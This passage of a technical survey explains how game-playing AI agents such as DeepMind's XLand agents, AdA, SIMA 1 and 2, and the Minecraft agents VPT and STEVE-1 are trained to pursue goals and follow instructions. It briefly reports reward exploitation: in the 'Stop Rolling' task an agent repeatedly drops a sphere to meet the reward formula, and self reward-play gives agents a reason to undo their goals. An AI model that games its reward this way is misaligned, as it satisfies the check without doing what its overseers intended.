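The second filter means that an agent never trains on a task it cannot yet do at all. It has to reach hard tasks through similar, easier ones, which is possible because a small change to an XLand world or goal usually changes the difficulty only slightly.

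The right thresholds change as agents improve, so Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. At intervals, a weaker agent received a copy of a stronger agent's network and thresholds, with small random changes to the thresholds. Over time, the accepted tasks came to have stronger opponents, more conflict between the players' goals and fewer options to choose from, although nobody had planned this progression.

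The filters do not help an agent that cannot yet do anything. The ordinary reward also gives a beginner a reason to avoid touching things, because it cannot see whether it is being rewarded and any change might end the reward. For the first stage of training, Stooke and colleagues replaced it with *self reward-play*, in which the reward is

r′ₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|.

One training objective for the XLand agents rewards an agent each time it switches between satisfying its goal and not satisfying it. If the goal is to have two spheres near each other, the agent earns a reward for bringing them together, another for separating them, and so on. Each success gives the agent a new task that it is likely to manage, since it only has to undo what it has just done.

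Self reward-play teaches agents to reach many goals but gives them the wrong motivation. An agent trained this way will bring the spheres together when told to, but will then have a reason to pull them apart. Training therefore used self reward-play for only the first two of its five generations, and the ordinary reward for the other three.

From the second generation on, agents partly imitated the previous generation's best agent for their first four billion steps. They imitated this teacher only when they had not just received a reward, so it helped them to reach the goal but did not affect what they did after that. This was probably important for the third generation, whose teacher had learnt to undo its own successes. The best agent of each generation also became a co-player for later generations.

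### Results on held-out games

The test set has 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The agent played each pair with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. One co-player never moves, another moves at random, and the rest are agents trained earlier in the project, some of them on simpler games. Stooke and colleagues kept the test worlds out of training and rejected any training game that matched a test game, even if the two matched only after swapping object colours.

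Their simplest measure is participation, the share of tasks in which the agent earns any reward. The final agent participated in 95 per cent of tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and concluded that a person could not have done them either. Most required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

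Participation is easy to achieve, because it takes only one rewarded step out of 900. The second generation reached 91 per cent even though its training had rewarded it for abandoning each goal as soon as the goal was met.

A more demanding measure includes how long the agent keeps its goal satisfied. Raw totals are hard to compare across games because some goals take seconds to reach and others take most of the episode. So Stooke and colleagues divided the agent's score on each game by a reference score from the best mixture of agents they had already trained for comparison. They then ranked the games from the agent's worst to its best.

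| | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score at the median | 79% | 112% |

The 10th-percentile figure means the final agent scored at least 82 per cent of the reference on nine-tenths of the games. Stooke and colleagues ignored scores above the median when comparing agents, so that excellent play on some games could not make up for failure on others.

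A median of 112 per cent means that the agent beat the reference agents, which were not perfect themselves. If the best reference agent kept a goal satisfied for 400 steps and the new agent managed 448, the new agent would score 112 per cent. But if a perfect player could have managed 800, the new agent would have achieved only 56 per cent of what was possible. Nobody knows the true maximum for most XLand games, but it cannot exceed 900. The final agent averaged 585 on a separate set of hand-written tasks, so it achieved at least 65 per cent of the best possible score on them.

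Stooke and colleagues also removed parts of the training method to see which mattered. In the early stage, agents trained with the full method reached 84 per cent participation after 16 billion steps. Participation fell substantially as they removed dynamic task generation and the elements of self reward-play one after another, and the agent learnt nothing useful once all of these were gone.

The later-stage comparison used 10th-percentile scores after 20 billion steps. Without the evolving population, the best agent's score fell by about 20 per cent. Also replacing the goal-attention network with a simpler one reduced it by about another 30 per cent. Removing only dynamic task generation reduced the score by about 65 per cent. The choice of training tasks therefore mattered more than the goal-attention network.

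The high normalised scores are good evidence that the agents used the goals they were given. XLand goals often conflict (one may require a player to see its opponent, another to stay out of sight), so no single routine would do well at all of them. The agents also could not use the reward to work out the goal by trial and error.

### Tasks written by hand

The test games came from the same kind of generator as the training games. To test the agents in less familiar situations, Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill.

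In one of these, "Stop Rolling", a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope. The agent earns a reward while the sphere isn't touching the floor at the bottom and the agent isn't holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning a reward during each fall. This satisfied the formula, but the task's name suggests a different solution. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the episode.

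Another task required a black cube and a yellow cube each to be near a purple one but apart from each other. The solution is a line with purple in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes into different arrangements for most of a minute and stopped once it had found one that worked. Since it could not see its reward, it must have recognised the solution from the image. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent has a general habit of experimenting like this when it has no better plan.

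The same habit may explain the agent's best-known use of a tool. The agent had to get near a pyramid on a higher floor, in a world without ramps. In training, there was always a way up. The agent began throwing objects around, and a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze it there and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say that the throwing could have been a search for a hidden ramp or just a tendency to move things around when stuck. Either way, the agent used the ramp once it had one, but the episode does not show that it set out to build one.

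Its failures fit the more modest reading:

- Several tasks could be solved only by building more than one ramp, and the agent never earned any reward in them.
- In others, a chasm separated the agent from the object it had to approach. It needed to build a bridge, but it walked into the chasm and could not get out. Training worlds have no inescapable places, so it had never had a reason to avoid them.
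- In one task, the agent had to get the other player onto a particular floor. That player was trying to stay near the agent, so the agent could simply have led it there. It did not find this out, though a little extra training was enough to solve an easier version.

The last task resembles the test tasks that Stooke and colleagues classed as impossible. It is possible only because of how this co-player behaves. An agent that cannot see other players' goals would have to find this out by experiment.

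Training also influenced how the agents pursued a goal when there was more than one way to achieve it. In one experiment, an agent could achieve its goal by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while its opponent wanted the yellow sphere on a grey floor. The two spheres were equally far away. Later versions of the agent chose the purple sphere, which its opponent did not need, more often than earlier versions did, although this did not necessarily raise their score in that game.

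### AdA: working out hidden rules

The physics of the 2021 agents' world never changed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes a DeepMind successor to these agents, AdA (Adaptive Agent), which had to discover some of the rules of each new world.

Its version of XLand has *production rules*, which turn objects into other objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. Depending on the task, the agent can see the whole rule, none of it, or a version with some of the objects or the triggering relation hidden. Goals are simpler than before, since each is a single statement or its negation, without "and" or "or". AdA always sees its goal and, unlike the earlier agents, the reward it received at the previous step.

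In a task called "Wrong Pair Disappears", the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains none. The agent can create one by bringing the right pair of objects together, but bringing the wrong pair together destroys objects it needs and makes the task impossible until it restarts. The agent receives only the final goal, not these rules, so it has to experiment to find the subgoal, which is to bring a particular pair together. Training tasks had chains of one to four such steps, along with irrelevant objects and rules that led to dead ends.

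Each task runs several times in a row so that it is worthwhile for the agent to experiment. Each run, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so anything AdA learns about the new task must be stored in its memory. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning across very many tasks teaches the network how to learn within a single one. During training, AdA had between one and six trials at each task.

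On "Wrong Pair Disappears", AdA tried combinations of objects when it had only one or two trials. With more trials, it collected the right pair more and more efficiently. By the last of eight trials, its score was close to that of a copy given extra training on the test tasks.

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator as the training tasks. Its final score improved with extra trials on more than 80 per cent of them, and it kept improving up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as it had trained on. Scores are again relative, this time to the copy with extra training, and can exceed 100 per cent if AdA outperforms that copy or scores higher by chance.

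The researchers also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rule. Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the people's, especially over the first few trials. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable because the people reported lag. AdA succeeded on some tasks that people could not do, such as moving many objects on a small plateau without knocking them off.

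Training AdA took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips, including a week to train a smaller agent that AdA imitated at the start. As with the earlier agents, selecting tasks of suitable difficulty greatly improved the result. Networks with a memory that could look back at specific earlier moments learned to adapt, while a standard recurrent network hardly did. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks also gave better results than using 200 million.

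The variety of training tasks mattered as well as the quantity. When every task took place in the same empty room, networks above a certain size did worse than smaller ones. With many different landscapes, performance kept improving with network size well beyond that point. But the two sets of agents had different teachers, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference.

One result suggests a limit to how far AdA plans its experiments, although they look purposeful. With eight trials ahead, the agent could use the first to gather information, whereas with only one it should try to score immediately. AdA is told how many trials remain, yet its scores on the first trial were almost identical in the two cases. Bauer and colleagues say that this might be the best policy for these tasks. It might also result from training, which rewarded points in every trial and gave more weight to early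 points.

Because AdA is shown its reward, it could remember which actions were rewarded and do better in the next trial without using its goal. Its improvement over trials is therefore good evidence that it can learn a task quickly, but weaker evidence that it acts on the goal it was given than the 2021 scores are for the earlier agents.

### Open versions of XLand

DeepMind did not release XLand, and few universities could have afforded to train at its scale for five weeks. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) therefore built *XLand-MiniGrid*, a free version that replaces the 3D landscape with a flat grid. It runs at millions of steps per second on graphics processors and comes with sets of up to three million different tasks, some with as many as 18 rules.

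In one example, the agent has to put a blue pyramid beside a purple square, which turns the two into a red circle, and then put the red circle beside a green circle. If it puts the purple square beside a yellow circle instead, it can no longer succeed in that trial.

The three projects differ in what the agent can see:

| | Goal | Reward | Rules that transform objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agents (2021) | Visible | Hidden | None |
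| AdA (2023) | Visible | Visible | Visible, partly hidden or fully hidden |
| Main XLand-MiniGrid experiments (2023) | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |

In XLand-MiniGrid's main experiments, the agent isn't told its goal and has to work it out from the reward. These experiments test adaptation rather than whether an agent adopts a goal it has been given, although researchers can reveal the goal and the rules. Nikulin and colleagues found that a standard agent struggled even with their less varied sets of tasks, particularly when it had to generalise to new tasks.

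### New combinations of familiar parts

XLand's held-out goals were new only as combinations. The network receives each statement in a goal as a code for a relation and for the colours and shapes involved. Stooke and colleagues kept whole games out of training, but not individual statements. A test game could combine "near", "hold" and "purple sphere" in a way the agent had never met, but the agent had learnt what each meant from many other games. The results do not show what it would do with a new relation, such as "behind", or a new colour, and it could not receive such a goal without a change to its inputs.

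The goal language also limits which goals can be set. The reward depends only on the current state of the world, so a goal cannot directly express an order of events, such as "touch the pyramid and then go to the blue floor". AdA's tasks often require steps in a certain order, but that order comes from the production rules, not the goal. XLand-MiniGrid also builds its goals from a fixed list of conditions and objects, and Matthews and colleagues' *Craftax* agents had a fixed list of goals.

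Agents can also fail at goals expressed in familiar terms. In a task called "Spacer Tool", AdA had an ordinary kind of goal, bringing two objects together, but both objects would vanish if it lifted them or touched them with its body. The solution was to push them with a third object, which people managed but AdA did not. Situations that call for such a tool are extremely rare in XLand.

Bauer and colleagues also gave AdA demonstrations by letting another player control its body for the first trial while it watched. When that player was a copy of AdA with extra training, AdA did better afterwards than it did without help, though not as well as the demonstrator. Human demonstrations worked remarkably well on some tasks, but they could not make up for experience missing from AdA's training tasks.

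## How are agents trained to follow instructions in ordinary language?

XLand's goals were formulas over a fixed list of objects, colours and relations, so they could not express a request such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". An agent that takes ordinary language can receive that request, or any other typed request, with no change to its inputs. Such an agent is harder to train because XLand's simulator could check any of its goals, whereas a commercial game does not record whether a pile of rocks marks a spot.

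*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) gives making a pile of rocks as an example of an instruction that a game cannot check. The researchers trained DeepMind's first SIMA agent (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), now known as SIMA 1, to copy people, without using any reward. SIMA 2 also learns by copying people, but it starts from Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, and is then trained with reinforcement learning on instructions that a program can check.

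### Screen images in, key presses out

Both agents receive an instruction and the picture a player would see, and send back key presses and mouse movements. Google DeepMind (2024) stressed that SIMA 1 needs neither a game's source code nor a special programming interface. SIMA 2 can press 96 different keys, click, and move the mouse in fixed steps.

Many game-playing programs have an easier way to control the game than SIMA does. In October 2026, four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon beat the final boss of *Minecraft* using a code library called Mineflayer to control their characters, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. SIMA instead has to find the right menu by sight and move the mouse to hit a target. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google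 DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

The human interface makes imitation simple, because a recording of a person contains exactly what the agent would see and do in the same position. It also lets one agent play many games without being redesigned for each. SIMA 1's developers used seven commercial games and four research environments. The player is a Viking trying to survive in the wilderness in *Valheim*, an engineer building factories on an alien planet in *Satisfactory*, and a destructive goat in *Goat Simulator 3*.

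A commercial game does not pause while the network computes, so the scene has changed by the time an action arrives. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore trained SIMA 1 to predict what a person did slightly after each image, and kept the same delay when the agent played. Each running copy of a game also needs a graphics processor, which rules out running hundreds or thousands at once, as reinforcement learning often does, so recorded human play was a more practical starting point.

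### Instructions before and after the action

DeepMind had developed this approach in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of objects where it trained agents from 2020 onwards. The agents learnt by imitating people who interacted there. In some sessions one person, the *setter*, told another, the *solver*, what to do. The researchers later added reinforcement learning from human feedback. SIMA 1 reused the setter-solver method and much of the Playhouse agents' network design. It also trained in a version of the Playhouse with better graphics and new activities such as cooking and painting. But a single house offers a limited range of things to do, and the SIMA project set out to apply the same idea to many worlds at once.

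The SIMA recordings come mainly from two procedures. In one, a person plays alone and freely, then watches the recording and describes what they did, attaching each description to particular frames. In the other, a setter watches the screen and gives live instructions to a solver, who has the controls. Hu and colleagues had used a similar division of labour in MiniRTS. Both SIMA procedures produce stretches of play paired with a sentence, which training uses as the instruction g. However, Bolton and colleagues point out that descriptions written afterwards have no causal link to what the player intended, whereas a setter's instruction always comes before the actions.

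An invented example shows why this matters for learning to obey. Suppose a rock near the player's base in a game mostly yields stone but yields iron 10 per cent of the time, while a vein across the valley yields iron 90 per cent of the time. People playing freely usually want stone, so they make 90 of 100 trips to the rock. Afterwards they describe each trip by what they brought home.

| | Near rock | Far vein |
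|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding iron | 10% | 90% |
| Trips in free play | 90 | 10 |
| Trips described afterwards as "mine iron" | 9 | 9 |
| Trips by solvers told to "mine iron" | 0 | 100 |

An agent that clones the free-play recordings learns to respond to "mine iron" by going to the near rock half the time and to the vein the other half. The near rock yields iron on 10 per cent of trips and the vein on 90 per cent, so this agent finds iron on 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50 per cent of its trips. An agent that clones the solvers goes to the vein every time and finds iron on 90 per cent. Both agents can walk to the vein equally well. Their results differ because the solvers were trying to get iron, while half of the free players who got it were trying to get something else.

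The recordings of the solvers' ten trips on which the vein yields nothing are also useful, because they still show what a person does when told to mine iron. In free play, an unsuccessful search for iron would probably be given a different description, or none. This is the weakness of hindsight relabelling for cloning, and it is worse when outcomes depend on luck. In the three-by-three grid, by contrast, a step to the right always led to the same cell, so the outcome reliably indicated which action would produce it again.

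A setter can also change their mind. Behaviour cloning maximises the average of log π(a | h, g), and the most a network can gain on that measure by reading the instruction is

I(a; g | h) = E[ log p(a | h, g) − log p(a | h) ],

where p(a | h, g) and p(a | h) are the frequencies of actions in the recordings, with and without knowledge of the instruction. Someone halfway through felling a tree in free play will almost certainly go on chopping. The network can predict this from the preceding images, so the description "chop down the tree" adds almost nothing. Now suppose that, at this point, a setter says "carry on" half the time and "go back to the ship" the other half. Without the instruction, the best possible prediction is an even split. With it the network can be nearly certain, which is a gain of up to log 2, or about 0.69. Interruptions thus put pressure on the network to read the instruction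 at the moments when obedience and habit conflict.

Descriptions written afterwards still have some use. The left-turn key always turns the player left, so for simple skills it makes little difference whether the words "turn left" came before or after. These descriptions also cover varied, natural play that no setter would have thought to request. The problem should be worse for tasks that are longer or depend more on luck. Neither SIMA report compares an agent trained only on setter-solver pairs with one trained only on free play, so the size of the effect is unknown.

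For SIMA 2, DeepMind also recorded "game-tasks", in which a player starts from a saved game with an instruction such as "Craft a stone axe" and plays until they think the task is done or time runs out. Other people then judged whether the player had succeeded.

### SIMA 1's network

SIMA 1 mostly learnt to carry out instructions that take less than about ten seconds, such as "go to your ship" or "open the exosuit menu". Short instructions recur across games, and a person can issue several in a row for a longer task.

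The network combined models that DeepMind had already trained on other material with parts trained from scratch. One pretrained model, SPARC, had learnt to match details of images to text, and another, Phenaki, had learnt to predict video. Abi Raad and colleagues trained both further on game footage and used their internal representations of the screen, but did not use Phenaki to generate future frames. Another component kept a memory of earlier moments. Newly trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, combined the screen, the instruction and the memory into a summary of the situation, and a policy network turned the summary into the next eight actions. The network learnt both to clone human actions and to predict whether the goal had been completed.

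The part of SIMA 1 that processed instructions, unlike its vision models, had no pretraining. Bolton and colleagues later explained that this confined SIMA 1 to the vocabulary of its own annotated recordings. The agent also could not reply, ask for clarification or accept a picture as an instruction.

### Classifier-free guidance

A cloned agent inherits people's habits along with their responses to instructions. If players who see a tree usually chop it down, the agent may lean towards chopping even when someone has asked it to open the map. Abi Raad and colleagues countered this during play with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation. At each step they ran the policy with the instruction and again with the instruction left out, and exaggerated the difference:

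π_CFG = π(image, language) + λ ( π(image, language) − π(image, ·) ).

Here π stands for the scores (logits) that the network assigns to actions before converting them into probabilities, and the dot marks the missing instruction. The number λ sets the strength of the guidance, and with λ = 0 the policy is unchanged. With invented scores for two actions, the calculation looks like this:

| | Told to "open the map" | No instruction | Guided, λ = 1 |
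|---|---|---|---|
| Score for chopping the tree | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Score for pressing the map key | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Probability of pressing the map key | 38% | 8% | 82% |

The instruction alone raised the probability of the right key from 8 to 38 per cent, but chopping was still more likely. Guidance makes the right key more likely than chopping.

Guidance multiplies p(a | h, g) by the ratio p(a | h, g) / p(a | h), raised to the power λ. By Bayes' rule, that ratio is proportional to p(g | a, h), the probability that a player who took action a had received the instruction g. Guidance therefore raises the probability of actions that are characteristic of the instruction, relative to actions that players take regardless of instructions. For example, opening the map is strong evidence that the player was asked to open it, but chopping a tree is weak evidence of any instruction because players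 often do it anyway.

If the instruction has no effect on the network's output, the two sets of scores are identical and guidance changes nothing, whatever the value of λ. Guidance can therefore only strengthen a response to instructions that the network has already learned in training. Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA 1 with and without guidance in three research environments, including the Playhouse. The agent succeeded noticeably less often without guidance, but still much more often than an agent trained without language. The weights were the same with and without guidance, which suggests that the unguided agent failed some tasks because its default behaviour outweighed the instruction, not because it lacked the skill.

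### How well SIMA 1 did

SIMA 1's developers evaluated it on 1,485 tasks in seven environments. In the research environments, the simulator could check the result. In the space exploration game *No Man's Sky* and in *Valheim*, software could often detect success from on-screen messages. Elsewhere, typically five people who knew the game well judged a video of each attempt. They were told to be strict and to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

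The agent did better in the Playhouse and another simple research environment than in the commercial games. It was weaker at skills that need precise movement or a good sense of space, such as combat, building and using tools. On a set of *No Man's Sky* tasks it succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for experienced players and 11 per cent for the agent without language. Some players failed because, when told to recharge a mining beam, they opened the starship's menu first, so their score does not measure what they were able to do.

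Training on many games at once helped SIMA 1, which scored on average 67 per cent higher than agents that each learnt from recordings of a single environment. The pretrained vision models also improved the overall result, although in three of the seven environments the gain was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

The researchers also looked for a test that was easier to run. They measured how well an agent predicted human actions in recordings it had not trained on. Beyond the most basic skills, this was at most weakly related to the agent's success in the game, even though behaviour cloning improves this kind of prediction. An agent can predict most of the actions in a long walk correctly and still miss the one click at the end that completes the task.

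### From Gemini to SIMA 2

SIMA 2 is a vision-language-action model, meaning it was pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output actions. Bolton and colleagues began with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model that responds quickly enough for real-time play. Gemini's pretrained knowledge was not enough for it to act reliably in the same worlds. Without gameplay training, Flash-Lite succeeded on the automatically checked tasks 3.2 per cent of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0 per cent, even after considerable work on the prompts.

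The agent acts by writing text in a fixed format, which an ordinary program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can therefore also write private reasoning and replies to the user in the same stream, and it decides at each step which to produce. Its input includes recent frames, earlier instructions and its own previous reasoning.

In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate recordings of human play. DeepMind mixed these recordings with data from Gemini's original training, because other researchers had found that training such models on actions alone could destroy their ability to hold a conversation. Bolton and colleagues call the mixture crucial, but they report no scores for an agent trained without it.

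Human recordings contain no reasoning, since players do not write down their thoughts as they play. The team therefore selected a fairly small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue that fit what the player could see and did next. They called the result *bridge data* because it connects language with action. The examples include recovering from mistakes, following several instructions in turn and answering questions about the scene. Some end with the player standing still, to teach the agent to stop when it has finished.

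This lets SIMA 2 follow instructions that SIMA 1 could not. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", the agent reasons that the description fits a red house down the street, tells the user where it is going and walks there. It also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. It can interpret an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji, or a rough sketch of a tree, as a request to chop down a tree.

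Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning in the bridge data to match actions that a person had already taken, so the reasoning did not cause those actions, just as a description written after free play did not cause the play. Cloning such examples teaches an agent to produce reasoning and actions that go together, but it does not guarantee that the actions depend on the reasoning. The tomato example is better evidence that they do, because the instruction never names the colour of the house. But it is a single success, and the network could also have worked out the colour without using the written reasoning.

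### Rewarding the agent for doing as told

After cloning, SIMA 2 was trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that each consist of a saved game state, an instruction and a checking function. The agent starts from the saved state, tries to carry out the instruction, and receives a reward if the result passes the function's check. Some tasks are questions about the scene, and the agent earns the reward by answering correctly.

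DeepMind collected most of the tasks by placing people in random game states and asking them to suggest several things a player could do from there. This helps teach agents to obey, because no single routine can satisfy several different instructions from the same starting point, just as none could satisfy XLand's conflicting goals.

The team generated further tasks by running the checking functions over human recordings. Whenever a function detected an achievement, they paired it with a nearby game state to create a new task. Like the free players' descriptions, these instructions come from hindsight, but with reinforcement learning the agent has to find its own way to the goal instead of copying the player. A method that worked once by luck will go unrewarded on most attempts. In the iron example, an agent that kept returning to the near rock would be rewarded on only a tenth of its trips,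 so training would make it more likely to go to the vein.

The team removed tasks that people could not complete within a time limit. They also gave the agent additional rewards on some tasks to make it follow instructions more closely, but they do not describe how they calculated these rewards.

This method cannot yet train an agent on every instruction a person might type. A checking function for a commercial game has to rely on messages, colours on the screen or the agent's own key presses. Gathering wood may produce a message that software can read, but a pile of rocks produces no such message. For requests like the latter, SIMA 2 depends on imitation and on whatever carries over from the tasks DeepMind could check.

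### Success rates in the training games

Bolton and colleagues wrote a larger and harder set of tests for SIMA 2. Many more of the tasks consist of a sequence of instructions. The agent gets each instruction after completing the previous one, and failing any of them fails the whole sequence. Some tests also check that the agent stops when it has finished. Bolton and colleagues report in their announcement that they scored SIMA 1 again on the new tests and it did worse than on the old ones, so its results from 2024 and 2025 are not comparable.

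SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives overall success rates for the new tests. The *No Man's Sky* figures are from Abi Raad and colleagues.

| Tests | SIMA 1 | SIMA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected *No Man's Sky* tasks (2024) | 34% | – | 60% |
| New tests (2025) | 31% | 65% | 71% |

SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as SIMA 1. The improvement was similar whether people judged the videos or software checked the result, so SIMA 2 had probably not just learnt to satisfy the software's checks. But DeepMind changed the base model, the recordings and the training method together, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from Gemini and how much from reinforcement learning.

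The gap between SIMA 2 and people varied with the skill:

- In interaction (using a machine, talking to a character) and object management (picking things up, buying a chair), SIMA 2 came close to human performance.
- It lagged further behind in gathering resources, such as mining limestone or fishing.
- Combat remained difficult. To hunt a deer in *Valheim*, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly. If the deer runs, the chase demands split-second decisions and some luck.

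The human scores also need careful interpretation. The players had experience of the games but faced the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. They often ran out of time because of slow connections, awkward controls or a moment's inattention at the start. Bolton and colleagues found that people did better without the limits, especially in combat. SiliconANGLE does not specify which condition its 71 per cent refers to. In sequences of instructions, people saw all the steps from the outset, whereas the agent received them one at a time. The results show that SIMA 2 can carry out many short instructions about as reliably as a player under tight time limits, which is a narrower achievement than playing the games as well as a person.

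### What gameplay training cost Gemini

Training a general model to press keys can damage its other abilities. Bolton and colleagues tested SIMA 2 on three benchmarks unrelated to games and compared it with a version of Gemini that had no SIMA training. The changes are relative to that version's scores.

| Benchmark | After cloning | After cloning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
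| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

Cloning lowered the model's mathematics score by about a quarter. After reinforcement learning, the score was about 15% below the original, but the loss in code had doubled and the loss in science had grown slightly. Bolton and colleagues describe the losses as minor. That is fair compared with models that lost the ability to converse, but the mathematics loss after cloning was substantial.

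These benchmarks do not measure the abilities an agent most needs to follow instructions, such as understanding an indirect request or remembering a condition from earlier in the conversation. For harder requests, DeepMind also tried having the larger Gemini Pro give instructions to SIMA 2, which does not change the larger model's abilities.

### Developments in 2026

*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), published in August 2026, still describes SIMA 2 rather than a later version. Earlier that year, DeepMind had announced a research partnership with the studio behind *EVE Online*, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003. The work begins in an offline copy of the game. Plans in *EVE Online* can take weeks or months, but SIMA 2 keeps only a short stretch of play in memory so that it can respond quickly. An agent with such a short memory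 would have to keep following an instruction long after the words had dropped out of its input.

Models that generate interactive worlds may make new training environments easier to obtain. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, October 2026) introduced one that works in real time, and DeepMind has suggested using such worlds to train agents like SIMA, according to Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. A Genie 4 scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, long enough for a dozen of SIMA 1's ten-second instructions but not for a long project. Generated worlds also have no built-in test of whether an agent has followed an instruction. When SIMA 2 practised in worlds from the earlier Genie 3, Gemini scored it from video, so what the agent learnt depended on how Gemini interpreted the instruction.

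## How well do Minecraft agents do what they are told?

*Minecraft* players explore a randomly generated world of blocks, which they can dig up, craft into tools and build with. The game has no fixed storyline and gives no score for most things players do. A researcher can ask an agent to dig a hole, shear a sheep or build a house without conflicting with a built-in goal such as winning.

Many requests also depend on earlier steps. A player who wants a diamond has to work through a chain like this one:

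log → planks → crafting table → wooden pickaxe → cobblestone → stone pickaxe → iron ore → iron ingot → iron pickaxe → diamond

Experienced players take about 20 minutes to reach the end of the chain, which is 24,000 actions at 20 a second. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) that even the first step, breaking a log, takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent pressing keys at random would manage that about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Agents that play with a mouse and keyboard therefore usually start by copying people.

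### MineDojo and MineCLIP

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a suite of about 3,100 *Minecraft* tasks. For half of them, such as "find material and craft a gold pickaxe", the simulator can check whether the agent succeeded. The other half are creative tasks with no simple check, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside.

To score creative tasks, Fan and colleagues trained a model called MineCLIP on 640,000 short YouTube clips, each paired with what the narrator was saying. MineCLIP converts a sentence into one vector and 16 frames of video into another. Training moves the two vectors closer together if the sentence and the clip match and further apart if they don't, so their closeness measures how well a video fits a sentence.

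MineCLIP can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward the better the agent's last 16 frames match its instruction. Agents trained with this reward and a bonus for success hunted cows successfully in 84 per cent of attempts but sheared sheep in only 12 per cent. Fan and colleagues then gave two new instructions to an agent trained on 12 tasks. The agent had practised hunting cows and fighting spiders, but it hunted a pig successfully in only 1.3 per cent of attempts and collected spider string in 1.6 per cent. A little extra training raised these figures to 46 and 37 per cent. The agent probably already had much of the hunting skill but had not learnt to apply it to pigs.

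### VPT: skill without instructions

Online videos of *Minecraft* show what players saw but not which keys they pressed. To work out the missing key presses, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first paid people to play while software recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. The network got 91 per cent of key presses right. The team used it to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second network, VPT, to imitate the players' actions in those videos.

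When left to play for an hour, VPT chops down trees, makes planks, swims, hunts animals and climbs by jumping and placing blocks under its own feet. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. A version of VPT could make a diamond pickaxe after reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to it. But VPT's policy, π(a | h), has no input for a goal.

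Baker and colleagues also trained a version with a text input on 17,000 hours of captioned video. Players often announce what they are about to do ("let's go chop some trees"), so the network received the words spoken around each moment of play. This worked to some extent. The agent travelled further when given "I'm going to explore", and it gathered more seeds, wood or dirt when the text mentioned them. The researchers could not get it to pick flowers or hunt. When the text asked for a wooden pickaxe but the agent had the materials for a stone one, which is stronger, it often made the stone one, following the habits of human players, who rarely make a wooden pickaxe when they have stone.

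### STEVE-1: giving VPT a goal input

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that combines VPT's skills with MineCLIP's vectors. The extra training took about $60 of computing time.

The goal is the MineCLIP vector of a 16-frame clip, less than a second of play. To get training examples, Lifshitz and colleagues took recordings and applied hindsight relabelling, treating what the screen showed at a randomly chosen moment as the goal of the actions that led up to it. They then chose another moment 15 to 200 frames later and did the same again. An invented recording shows the result:

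| Frames | What the player did | Goal given to the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | Walked to a tree and broke a log | Clip of a log breaking |
| 91–130 | Turned round and walked away | Clip of open grassland |
| 131–300 | Dug into the ground | Clip of a deepening hole |

The goal changes within a single sequence, so the network practises switching goals. About a quarter of the recordings came from VPT models playing by themselves, with the researchers switching between models at random and occasionally turning the agent to face another way. Like a setter's interruptions in the SIMA recordings, these sudden changes give the network a stronger incentive to use its goal.

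The resulting agent accepts clips, so to accept words it needs a way to turn a sentence into the vector of a suitable clip. Lifshitz and colleagues trained a small network to do this, using 2,000 clips they had labelled by hand and 50,000 further pairs that MineCLIP had matched automatically. Giving the policy MineCLIP's text vectors directly worked less well.

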